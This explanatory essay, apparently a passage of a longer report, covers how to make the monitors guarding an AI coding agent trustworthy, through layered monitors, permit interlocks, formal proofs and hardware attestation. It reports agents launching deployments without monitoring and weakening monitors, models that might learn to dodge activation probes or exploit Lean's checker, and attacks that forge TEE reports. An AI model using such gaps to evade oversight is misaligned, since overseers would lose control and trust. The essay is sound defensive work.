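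When reliability engineers cannot list every shared cause of failure, their standard shortcut is a beta factor, the share of one component's failures that also disable the others. If the company's layers each fail 5% of the time and the beta factor is 10%, all three fail together at least 0.5% of the time, 40 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The factor is hard to choose because the company may have no record of joint failures to base it on.

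### When another guard makes things worse

Sagan (2004) argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that an extra layer can do harm, which never happens in these examples. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts told the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear power plants and weapons facilities. Sagan warned that this could increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

Sagan describes three ways an extra layer might reduce protection. A common-mode error is a fault in the added part that defeats the others, as when a new guard is working for the attackers. Social shirking means people take less care because they expect a colleague to catch the problem. Overcompensation means an organisation feels safer and so takes bigger risks.

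The company could run into all three. LiteLLM's vulnerability scanner was an additional guard, and attackers used it to steal the keys for publishing LiteLLM. An engineer who knows that two more layers will check a doubtful command may approve it more readily. Managers who have just paid for a third monitor may decide the agent can now work on the live customer database.

To see the effect of common-mode errors, suppose again that each monitor independently misses 5% of harmful actions, but also has a 0.2% chance of giving an attacker control of the whole system.

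| Monitors | Chance that all of them miss the harm | Chance that at least one gives the attacker control | Chance that harm gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.20% | 5.19% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.40% | 0.65% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.60% | 0.61% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 0.80% | 0.80% |
| 5 | Under 0.0001% | 1.00% | 1.00% |

The third monitor barely helps, and the fourth makes the company less safe. If the company let each monitor access only the log and the alert channel, that 0.2% might become much smaller, and more layers would then be worth having.

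The other two mechanisms are harder to predict because they depend on how people behave. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that a mechanism could reverse the benefit of redundancy, but not how often it does so in real organisations. Sagan's argument is best read as a reason to check what each new guard can access and how people will change their behaviour in response, not as a reason to use only one guard.

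### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

The findings on AI judges suggest that the company would gain most from a layer that examines different evidence from the existing layers. One candidate is a monitor that reads the numbers the agent's model computes internally as it produces each word.

Anthropic is putting more effort into monitors that read a model's internal activity, partly because more capable models may do more of their thinking without writing it down (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. A monitor that reads internal activity has a chance of catching a plan that never appears in the text.

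One way to make that activity readable is to translate it into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two language models. One describes a piece of internal activity in writing, and the other tries to rebuild the original activity from the description alone. No one has to supply correct descriptions in advance. A good reconstruction is evidence that the description captured what was in the original activity, but it is weaker evidence that a person reading the description will understand it correctly.

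Activation probes, which OpenAI also uses, take less compute. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both developed systems in which a probe screens the traffic and passes suspicious cases to a language model, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026). Both systems are designed to catch people misusing a model, for example to develop weapons or plan cyberattacks, and neither deals with a model that learns during training to avoid setting off the probe.

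This arrangement saves money, but harm gets through if either monitor misses it, because the language model examines only what the probe passes on. If each independently misses 10%, the pair misses 19%. If both examined everything and either could raise the alarm, their miss rates would multiply and the pair would miss only 1%. OpenAI's screening classifiers carry the same risk, which may be a good reason for sending its internal coding agents' traffic straight to the reviewer model. A company that counts its layers should therefore check whether each one examines everything or only what the previous layer passes on.

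Anthropic already runs monitors based on translated internal activity, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They could still be a valuable additional layer. If the company's text-reading monitor missed 20% of harmful actions, an activity-reading monitor that caught half of those would reduce the combined miss rate to 10%. Nobody has published a joint miss rate for the two kinds of monitor on the same agent, so the real gain is unknown. The translator is also a language model, and it may share some of the text-reading monitor's blind spots.

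The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring methods as new, with limits that researchers understand poorly, and warns that some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops. Layered monitors protect a system only as long as the evidence they read remains useful, so the company would have to measure the joint miss rate again whenever it changed the agent or a monitor.

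### Whether layers end the chain of guards

Layers change the regress. If the company has three monitors with separate accounts, separate logs and different methods, an attacker who disables one still has to get past the other two. No single monitor then belongs to the trusted core, so the company can reasonably guard each one lightly, or not at all, and rely on the others.

However, the parts that the monitors share remain in the core. These might include an administrator who can override all three accounts, the software that records the agent's actions, the channel that carries alerts, and the policy that defines harm. Each needs a guard or a good reason to do without one. Extra layers therefore reduce the number of parts that need guards, but the chain of guards still ends in the same place.

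The company also needs evidence that its layers are independent, and testing can provide only some of it. Suppose it tests three layers on 560 harmful actions, the number Yang used, and no action gets past all three. That is good evidence that the joint miss rate is below about 0.5%. Three independent layers that each miss 5% of harmful actions would have a joint miss rate of 0.0125%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below that figure, the company would need to test about 24,000 harmful actions with no joint misses. Few companies have that many realistic cases, so most claims of very low risk rest on an untested assumption that the layers are independent.

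This is good enough for many purposes. A company whose agent can do only limited, reversible damage may accept a joint miss rate of 0.5%, and it can reach that rate without deciding what ultimately guards its monitors. If one failure could be catastrophic, the remaining risk lies mostly in the few parts that every layer depends on, and adding more layers that depend on the same parts will not reduce that risk.

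## Ending the chain in a component small enough to verify

The parts that every layer depends on would need no guard of their own if people could check them completely. Engineers can do this for a program of a few hundred lines, though not for a language model with billions of weights. A company could make each guard simpler than the thing it guards, and end the chain at one so simple that engineers can prove it correct. This approach is better suited to keeping a monitor intact than to judging what an agent does.

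### The reference monitor

James Anderson described such a component in a 1972 report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson assumed that some users would write hostile programs. The report's answer was the reference monitor, a part of the system that compares every attempt to use a file or device with a table of permissions and refuses whatever the table does not allow. It has to meet three requirements:

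- It is always invoked, so no program can reach a file by another route.
- It is tamper-proof, so no program can change its code or its table.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

OpenAI's monitoring was not always invoked, since agents launched deployments without it, and it was not tamper-proof, since agents weakened it. Ordinary operating systems fall furthest short of the requirement to be small enough to verify. The Linux kernel, for example, has tens of millions of lines of source code, far too many for anyone to analyse completely.

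A reference monitor stays small by checking only exact rules, such as whether a program has permission to write to a file. It cannot determine whether the change would do harm.

### A permit that expires

The company in the running example could apply Anderson's requirements to a simple rule: the coding agent's permission to run expires unless the monitor renews it. Engineers call such an arrangement an interlock. A familiar one is the switch that stops a microwave oven when the door opens. The company's version could work like this:

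1. The agent sends every command to a gate, a small program on a separate machine. Only the gate has the credentials for the servers where commands run.
2. The gate writes the command in the log under the next number.
3. The monitor reads the log. Every 15 seconds, unless it has found something suspicious, it signs a new permit giving the job, the time and the number of the last entry it has read.
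4. The gate runs the command if its latest permit has a genuine signature, names the right job and is less than 60 seconds old, and if the command is at most ten entries past the last one the monitor has read. Otherwise the command waits.

If the monitor crashes or someone switches it off, the agent's permission expires within 60 seconds or ten commands, whichever comes first. The agent stops without a renewal, so no watchdog has to detect the failure.

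Allowing ten unread commands is too many if one of them deletes a database, so the gate can require the monitor to read a dangerous command before it runs. This delays the command by about 15 seconds at most.

A shorter permit is safer but interrupts the agent more often. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 gets lost. A 20-second permit would lapse whenever a single renewal was lost, about six times a day. A 60-second permit would lapse only when three renewals in a row were lost, or about once in 475 years if the losses were independent. They won't be, because a network outage blocks every renewal while it lasts, but the company wants the agent to stop during an outage.

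The permit can cover alerts too. The gate could require a recent confirmation that the engineer on duty had received a test alert. This requirement would have halted the agent in the OpenAI case where the monitor kept recording findings but no human received them.

The interlock does not help when the monitor is intact but wrong, because the monitor will keep renewing permits while the agent does harm. It also introduces new weaknesses, since anyone who steals the monitor's signing key can issue permits indefinitely, and anyone who can turn back the gate's clock can keep an old permit valid. The trusted core therefore includes the gate, its clock, the key and the network rules that block every other route to the servers. Each of these has a narrow, exact function, so engineers have a realistic chance of checking it.

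### Checking a proof without trusting its author

Engineers could use invariants to prove the gate correct, but proofs about real software are long, and a mistake in the proof could hide a mistake in the gate. The proof therefore needs checking too, which starts Yampolskiy's regress.

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Finding the factors reportedly took him three years of Sundays. Anyone can confirm the result with one long multiplication, without knowing how Cole found the factors or whether he was honest.

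Proofs work in the same way if the author writes out every step. Here is a small one about the gate.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the gate runs a command, then the gate has a valid permit. | The gate's code |
| 2 | If the gate has a valid permit, then the monitor signed a permit less than 60 seconds ago. | The gate's code |
| 3 | The gate runs a command. | Assumption |
| 4 | The gate has a valid permit. | Lines 1 and 3 |
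| 5 | The monitor signed a permit less than 60 seconds ago. | Lines 2 and 4 |

The checker needs only one rule here: from "A" and "if A, then B", it may accept "B". For line 4, it looks up lines 1 and 3 and confirms that they have this form. If the author had left out line 4 and justified line 5 by lines 1 and 3, the checker would have rejected the proof. It does not use the meaning of "permit". It also cannot check whether lines 1 and 2 are true of the gate, so in serious work engineers derive such lines from an exact model of the program and the processor.

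Programs called proof assistants, such as Lean and Rocq, do this on a large scale. The part that checks the steps is called the kernel, which is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes two ways to keep it separate from everything else. In the first, other programs can create theorems only by calling a few trusted functions. In the second, which Lean and Rocq broadly follow, other programs write out a complete certificate, and an independent checker then examines it. A company can check such a certificate again on another machine with different software.

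An AI that makes mistakes can then write the proof. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) points out that the checker automatically rejects invalid proofs, so an AI's hallucinations waste time but do no damage. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes an extreme case. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on 20 November 2026 was about 17 million lines of Lean, written with the help of Claude and far too long for any human to read. A day later, the organisation that develops Lean said it had run the proof through its checker and had full confidence in it.

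This does not refute Yampolskiy, since the kernel still has to be correct. But one small kernel can check every proof anyone writes, so many people have a reason to examine it, whereas few will examine a particular company's gate. A kernel is also useful alongside AI monitors. Ghanem argues that formal checks do not share the blind spots of a model that writes code, at least for the kinds of flaw they cover.

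### The price of a proof

Formal verification was rare for decades because it was expensive. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that researchers proved correct in 2009. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale*, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and its 200,000-line proof took 20 person-years. That is about half a working day per line of code. Kleppmann (2025) forecast in *Prediction* that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering.

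Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the verification company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

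According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned those tests into exact statements and proved that 239 entry points to the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, and Rocq checked them all. When Claude found a bug, it fixed the code and proved the new version. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, so ordinary testing had missed it.

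The guarantees cover only single-threaded programs for RISC-V, an open processor design, running in a simplified model of Linux. Each guarantee holds only for the inputs and assumptions stated in its theorem. Proving that a library never crashes also does not prove that its answers are correct.

The small operating system xv6, which universities use for teaching, is a closer comparison with seL4. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify its 6,657-line kernel in 102 days, including the time spent building the framework, and found 11 bugs in xv6. Their proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the kernel. That is roughly ten times the ratio for seL4, though length matters less when no one has to read the proof. The two researchers still did a good deal of work themselves, since their instructions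 to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

Their theorem covers safety (the kernel never does certain bad things) but not liveness (it eventually does the right thing). A similar proof about the company's monitor could show that it never sends a false alert without showing that it ever sends a true one. The interlock helps because it replaces the liveness requirement that the monitor keeps working with a safety requirement that no command runs without a fresh permit.

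The theorem also does not rule out information leaking between programs. If the agent and the monitor ran on the same verified xv6 machine, the proof would not guarantee that the signing key stayed secret from the agent, so the company should keep the key on a different machine.

### Simple controllers behind complex ones

A gate that only permits or refuses is enough when stopping is safe, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-flight, so its guard has to be able to fly it. The simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers have verified. The complex controller normally flies the aircraft. A small decision program monitors the aircraft's state and switches to the simple controller before the aircraft reaches a state that the simple controller could not handle. Sha's example was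 the Boeing 777, whose backup controller used the older control laws of the 747.

The decision program has to act early. Suppose a drone must stay inside a boundary and is flying towards it at 20 metres per second. If the simple controller takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the drone travels 10 metres before braking and another 50 before it stops. The decision program must therefore switch to the simple controller while the drone is still at least 60 metres inside the boundary, even though the complex controller has not yet made an error and may have been about to turn. Engineers can calculate this distance without knowing how the complex controller works.

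In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby extend the idea to a hierarchy of guards around AI. They consider it infeasible to understand a machine-learning system well enough to give strong assurance about its behaviour, so they put as little trust in it as possible. The first guards may use some machine learning, and simpler or different systems guard them in turn, with the chain "eventually bottoming out" in conventional software that engineers can verify. Their example is an AI-controlled drone that is safe as long as it stays in a set portion of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can detect a violation and an ordinary guidance system can correct it, without relying on the AI.

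A guard of this kind protects more than its miss rate suggests, because it largely avoids the problem of safeguards failing together. Suppose the company's other safeguards miss 5% of attempts to run a command while the monitor is off, and the company judges that there is a one in 1,000 chance that the gate has a fault that would let such a command through. If the gate has no such fault, it stops every attempt, including those that are hardest for the other safeguards to stop. If it has one, at worst it fails whenever the other safeguards do. So the chance that an attempt succeeds is at most 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000. Littlewood and Rushby published the general form of this argument in 2012. To support the same figure by testing alone, the company would need about 60,000 attempts without a failure.

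The calculation depends on the one-in-1,000 figure, which is a judgement about the quality of the proof and the engineering. It also fails if one mistake both weakens the other safeguards and puts a fault in the gate, as a wrong specification could.

A guard can also cause harm when it intervenes. Stopping the coding agent halfway through a change to the customer database could leave the data unusable. The company can avoid this by running each change as a transaction, which either finishes or leaves the data as it was.

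### Guards that have to interpret the world

A simple guard can enforce the drone's boundary because the drone's position is easy to measure. A self-driving car is harder to guard. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a conventional program can check whether a planned manoeuvre is safe if it has the positions of other road users, but those positions come from a vision system built with machine learning. If the vision system gets them wrong, even a perfect check can approve an unsafe manoeuvre.

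One partial remedy is a simple, conservative collision detector that applies the brakes, but it leaves out many hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a US study that sorted accidents into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. An emergency brake that reacts too readily also forces the main system to drive awkwardly to avoid setting it off. Another option is to change the job until a simple guard is enough. For example, a shuttle bus on an isolated track does not need to recognise pedestrians and cars.

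A coding agent is in one respect easier to guard than a car, because much of what it does reaches the gate as exact data, such as a file name or server address, and the gate does not have to interpret a camera image. But deciding whether 200 lines of new code contain a hidden backdoor is more like recognising a pedestrian, and the company still needs a language model or a person to do it.

The company can use the shuttle bus's solution by confining the agent to one project and a test server, so that exact rules cover more of the possible harm. Yang's experiment also shows that a layer of such rules can add a lot of protection even when it misses more than an AI judge does. Even so, the last and simplest guard in the chain is a gate that can keep the monitor switched on but can't check its verdicts.

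### Thompson's compiler

Engineers who have read every line of the gate's source code have still not checked the program that runs. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and it might add something. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password.
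2. Anyone who reads the compiler's source would notice this, so the attacker makes a further change. Whenever the compiler compiles a new copy of itself, it inserts both changes into the copy.
3. The attacker compiles this source once, installs the resulting compiler, and restores the original, clean source.

From then on, the source code of the compiler and the password program contains no trace of the attack, but the installed compiler still adds the secret password to the password program and inserts the attack into every new compiler it builds. On the company's network, the same trick could make the gate accept one particular expired permit.

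David Wheeler's reply is diverse double-compiling, which he published in 2005 and developed in a 2009 dissertation. To check a suspect compiler, an engineer first compiles its source with an unrelated compiler. The result contains different machine instructions from the suspect, because the two compilers translate differently, but it should behave as the suspect's source describes. The engineer then compiles the same source with this new compiler and compares the output with the suspect, bit by bit. If the suspect has not been tampered with, the two should be identical, because both come from the same source by the same method of translation, whereas a hidden attack would show up as a difference.

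The unrelated compiler may have bugs and even contain other attacks, as long as no attack in it would affect this test. The method therefore still requires some trust, but an attacker now has to plant matching attacks in two compilers of different origin. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source.

AI has made it practical to answer Thompson's attack more directly, by proving properties of the machine instructions themselves. Anthropic's proofs about the 123 libraries do this. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem is about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, which they explain means they don't have to trust any of the build tools. If a compiler had inserted a backdoor that violated the theorem, the proof would have failed. The proof checker is also compiled, however, so Thompson's attack can still reach it.

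### What the theorem leaves out

A proof establishes exactly what its theorem states. A slide presentation from Lean (2026) shows a theorem about a compression program, which states that compressing data and then decompressing the result returns the original data. This guarantee is useful, but it covers only files that the program compressed itself, not a file that an attacker has built by hand.

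kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports what happened when someone ran a verified version of the compression software zlib on random inputs. After 105 million runs, the verified code had held up. The test exposed two bugs outside it. One let an attacker make the program unavailable, which no theorem had ruled out. The other was a buffer overflow, an error that writes past the end of a block of memory, in the software that Lean programs need in order to run.

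The company's gate has a similar hole. Its theorem is that no command runs without a fresh permit. While a permit is valid, the agent could run a harmless-looking command that schedules another program to run on the server at three in the morning. That program would never pass through the gate, and the theorem would still be true. To close the hole, the company could make the servers stop every process belonging to a job when its permit lapses, and prove that they do. But somebody has to think of the hole first, and Metz makes the general point in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once real people use an application.

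AI can write much of a specification, but people have to decide whether it describes what they want. In a Google DeepMind project to verify the encryption code of the messaging app Signal, AI agents wrote millions of lines of Lean and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. The kernel cannot catch errors in that 1%, so they matter more than errors elsewhere.

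### False proofs that passed the checker

In 2026, people found several ways to make Lean accept proofs of false statements. AI models helped with all three of the best-documented cases.

On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a kernel error that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes, an attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, where simpler attacks would also work. People who followed the recommended procedure for untrusted proofs were safe. That procedure uses Comparator, a tool that builds the proof in a sandbox, compares its statement with a trusted copy, and passes the proof to the kernel separately.

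The next error was worse, because a proof that relied on it could pass Comparator. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' account. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. It relied on an error in how the kernel handles a complicated kind of definition. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers had a fix within an hour.

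A separate checker called nanoda did not have the same error. But according to Lean's notes on the fix, nanoda had a different one, and Kumar wrote a single proof that exploited both.

In the third case, the error was outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up text. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean displaying check marks beside a nonsensical proof a few lines long. A user who looked only at the check marks would have believed the proof, so the trusted core includes any software that displays the kernel's results.

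Hindustan Times presents several kernels written in different programming languages as a safeguard, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. This is a good argument when errors are accidental. If an honest but careless AI writes a faulty proof, the proof is very unlikely to exploit one bug in Lean and another in nanoda. But a second checker only adds work for someone who is looking for bugs. If each bug takes a week to find, getting a faulty proof past both checkers takes two weeks, and AI is making the search easier.

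The attacker could be the AI that writes the proof. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* warns that rewarding models for proofs that Lean accepts also rewards any model that learns to exploit Lean. Its two authors have bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof will pass Comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention. The author betting against it expects more bugs but thinks such exploits are brittle and that people who inspect a proof in several ways will expose them.

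Part of the trouble is that the proof assistant's kernel is not as small as it could be. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* discusses this after the Collatz case, and acknowledges that other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had such errors too. One remedy under development translates complicated definitions into simpler ones, which a simpler, verified kernel could then check. But checkers tend to get larger. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier, which decides whether small programs submitted by users are safe to run inside the kernel, has grown to more than 20,000 lines. In December, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reported that Claude had found a new bug in it.

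Proof is still a reasonable place to end the chain. The false proofs became public quickly, and anyone who has kept a proof can check it again, which they can't do with a monitor's verdict. Once the developers had repaired the kernel, the Collatz "disproof" no longer passed, and any other proof that relied on the same bug would fail too. The company can store the proof about its gate, run it through new versions of several checkers as they appear, and have people read the theorem each time the gate changes.

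The company also has to trust the operating system and hardware that run the checkers and the gate. Comparator's documentation, published by Lean, lists both among the things its sandbox relies on. Kaashoek and Zeldovich likewise assume that real processors match their model of RISC-V. And a proof about a particular sequence of bytes protects the company only if its gate is running those bytes.

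## Ending the chain in hardware

When an engineer logs in to the gate's machine to check which program is running, the answer comes from software on that machine. If an attacker has replaced the gate, the replacement can give the expected answer. Signed records have the same weakness. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, points out that a log of an AI agent's actions can be well formed, correctly signed and still misleading, because the software that writes and signs it is the same software whose integrity is in doubt. The company needs an answer from something its software cannot rewrite, for which a chip is the usual candidate.

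### How trust builds up from a chip

Measured boot records each program a computer loads, starting from the moment someone turns it on. The manufacturer builds in a first program that nobody can change and a secret key that should never leave the chip. The rest works like this:

1. The first program computes a hash of the second one, usually the firmware that starts the machine. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing one byte of the file gives a completely different hash.
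2. The first program adds the hash to a register in the chip, and only then runs the firmware.
3. The firmware does the same with the operating system, and the operating system does the same with the monitor.
4. When someone asks for a report, the chip signs the register's value with the secret key.

Software can add to the register but cannot overwrite it. Each addition follows the rule

new value = hash(old value followed by the hash of the next program).

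Suppose an attacker replaces the operating system. The firmware hashes the replacement before running it, so the register holds the wrong value before the replacement starts. The replacement can add more hashes, but it would have to find an input that brings the register back to the expected value. With SHA-256, a common hash function, that would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Restarting the machine clears the register, but the firmware then hashes the replacement again.

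Measured boot does not stop the false system from running. It only makes the report come out wrong, so somebody has to read the report and act on it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, gives this job to a verifier, separate from the machine that produces the report. The verifier first sends the machine a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and the chip includes the nonce in what it signs. The verifier then checks that

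- the signature comes from a key that the manufacturer has certified,
- the measurements match a list of expected values,
- the nonce is the one it just sent.

Without the nonce, an attacker could save a good report, replace the monitor, and send the saved report whenever anyone asked.

Sokolov tested these checks on a security chip simulated in software. The verifier accepted a valid report and detected a changed measurement of the AI model, an old report sent in answer to a new nonce, and a forged record of the agent's action attached to a genuine report. Because the chip was simulated, the experiment shows that the checks work together, but not that any real chip is secure.

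### Keeping the monitor's key from the administrator

Measured boot on an ordinary server covers a lot of software, and a flaw in any of it could let an attacker reach the monitor after the measurements are taken. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, reduces the amount of software that has to be trusted. The processor sets aside an area of memory, encrypts it, measures what goes into it, and keeps other software out. This blocks even the hypervisor, the program that runs a server's virtual machines, and therefore whoever administers the server. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines this way, and cloud providers rent these machines out as "confidential computing".

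In the company's interlock, a TEE could protect the key the monitor uses to sign the agent's permits. The monitor creates the key in protected memory when it starts and puts the matching public key in its attestation report. The gate checks the report and then accepts permits signed with that key. An administrator can still switch the monitor off, which halts the agent, but should not be able to read the key or run a different monitor without changing the measurement.

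The report describes what the processor loaded, possibly weeks ago. If an attacker exploits a bug in the monitor while it is running, the next report will still show the original measurement, even with a fresh nonce. The company can limit this risk by keeping the monitor simple and restarting it often.

The measurement also has to cover more than the monitor's code. Sokolov notes that attesting a particular AI model requires measuring the model itself, which not all deployments do. If the company measured only the code, someone could swap the weights or rewrite the instructions that define suspicious behaviour without changing the report.

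### Proof that a filter ran

People who use another company's AI agent have more reason to want such a report. The developer may advertise a safety filter without running it, and will probably refuse to publish the agent for users to check. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) offer a way to prove that the filter ran while keeping the agent private.

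The developer loads a public program, the wrapper, into a TEE. The wrapper contains an open-source filter, and the TEE measures both. The developer then loads the private agent, and the wrapper handles everything that goes into or comes out of it. With each response, the TEE signs a document containing

m, the measurement of the wrapper and filter, and

d = hash(x, r), where x is the user's input and r is the response.

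The user can compute the expected m from the public code and d from their own copy of the conversation. If both match and the signature is valid, the published wrapper produced that response to that input.

Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud. They simulated a dishonest developer who changed a line of the filter, a byte of the signed document, or the response shown to the user. The user's check caught all ten changes to the filter and all 100 changes to each of the other two. Running inside the TEE made filtering and responding 25% to 38% slower. Signing took about 100 milliseconds and checking took 5 milliseconds. The machine cost 18 times as much as the cheapest one that could run the agent, but still only about $140 a month.

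The proof does not show how well the filter works. One of the filters in the experiment, Llama Guard 3, caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were harmless. Even with perfect attestation, it would catch far less than a filter that was intact only nine times in ten but caught 95% of unsafe examples when intact, or about 86% overall. Users can recognise the filter's measurement only if the filter is public, so a dishonest developer can study it and design an agent that gets misleading answers past it. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

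The TEE does not measure the private agent, and a flaw in the wrapper might let the agent run commands inside the protected area and bypass the filter. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the private part to prompts, which cannot run as programs. But a proof covers only the response that comes with it, so the developer could run a second, unfiltered copy of the agent elsewhere, and users who did not ask for proof would not notice.

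A less obvious gap in the experiment was that Llama Guard did not run inside the TEE. The wrapper sent each text to an outside service and acted on the reply, so the proof showed that the wrapper had requested a verdict, but not which model gave it. Whoever controlled that service could have returned "safe" every time. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services. A company whose monitor calls a model through a gateway has the same gap, and to close it would have to run the model on attested hardware too.

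### Attacks that need a visit to the machine

All of this depends on the chip signing only true reports. Since October 2025, researchers have published several ways to make it fail.

In TEE.fail, the attacker has physical access to a server and controls its operating system. The attacker places a small device between the processor and a memory module and observes the encrypted data passing between them. Earlier research put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron.

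The memory encryption failed because it turns the same data into the same scrambled form each time, so an observer who cannot read the data can still recognise repeats. From these repeats, the researchers worked out the key that signs Intel's attestation reports, on a machine that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. With the key, they could sign a report about any program, including one running with no protection.

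The attacks also affected NVIDIA and AMD hardware. Language models usually run on graphics processors, and NVIDIA's have their own attestation. By forging the Intel part of the evidence, Chuang and colleagues could present an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own and run the work unprotected. On AMD hardware, they extracted signing keys from a standard cryptography library inside a protected virtual machine. The key the company's monitor uses to sign permits would be the same kind of target.

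The DDRop attack, disclosed in September 2026, uses a device that changes what the memory holds. The parts cost $159 (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026, *DDRop*). The attacker needs control of the server's software and one brief visit to install the device, and can do everything else remotely. The device runs at the memory's full speed, whereas the earlier devices had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice.

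DDRop makes some writes to memory disappear. The old data stay in place and still decrypt correctly, because the processor checks that memory is encrypted but not that it is current. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare this to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates, whose owner cannot tell that the latest entry is missing. On Intel's TDX, they used this flaw to give their own virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one. Intel's optional stronger memory protection did not prevent that forgery. The effect on AMD's processors is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

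Neither attack has a simple software fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption in its current processors with an update, and SC Media says the same of the missing check behind DDRop. The repetitive encryption was a deliberate trade-off. Intel's earlier design for personal computers did not use it but could protect only 512 MB of memory, while the server version can protect up to 1 TB. The company's gate, a few hundred lines of code, would fit easily into 512 MB, but a monitor with billions of weights would not.

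### Forged reports without a visit

The Fabricked attack, made public in April 2026, needs no physical access. The attacker must control the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware, as a cloud provider normally does. AMD's design is supposed to be safe even against an attacker with that control, since customers should have to trust only the processor, AMD's own firmware and the contents of their virtual machine.

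AMD's processors contain a small security processor that sets up the protection and signs the attestation reports. It relies on the motherboard's firmware to lock some settings that control where memory traffic goes. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, found that the security processor never checked whether the firmware had locked them. By misusing those settings, they prevented it from setting up the table that keeps the hypervisor out of protected memory, but the machine still reported a normal start. They could then make a modified virtual machine produce the report of an unmodified one every time. They could also get into a virtual machine after it had passed attestation, and no later report would reveal the change.

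AMD could patch this, and its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists firmware updates for three generations of server processors, released between 26 November and 15 December 2025. It also gives the lowest firmware version a customer should accept in an attestation report. AMD derives each signing key partly from the firmware version, so a machine with old firmware should not be able to claim the new version. The company's gate should enforce that minimum version, because a verifier that checks only the signature and the measurement would still accept reports from unpatched machines.

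Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about the flaw in August 2025, and customers learned of it the following April. The researchers point out that cloud providers have to hear about such a flaw before their customers do, so that they can install the update, yet in confidential computing the provider is the possible attacker. Even a customer who checked every report carefully that winter had no reason to insist on the new version, because the flaw was not yet public.

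Other attacks on the same security processor followed. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) made it write values chosen by the attacker. In May, AMD (2026) announced fixes for further flaws, one of which might let someone with administrator rights run their own code on the processor. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack published in September that again misdirects memory traffic and forges valid reports, using only software. A current firmware version is therefore useful evidence that a machine has the fixes for reported flaws, but AMD's record in 2026 gives little reason to assume that no others remain.

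### A genuine report from another machine

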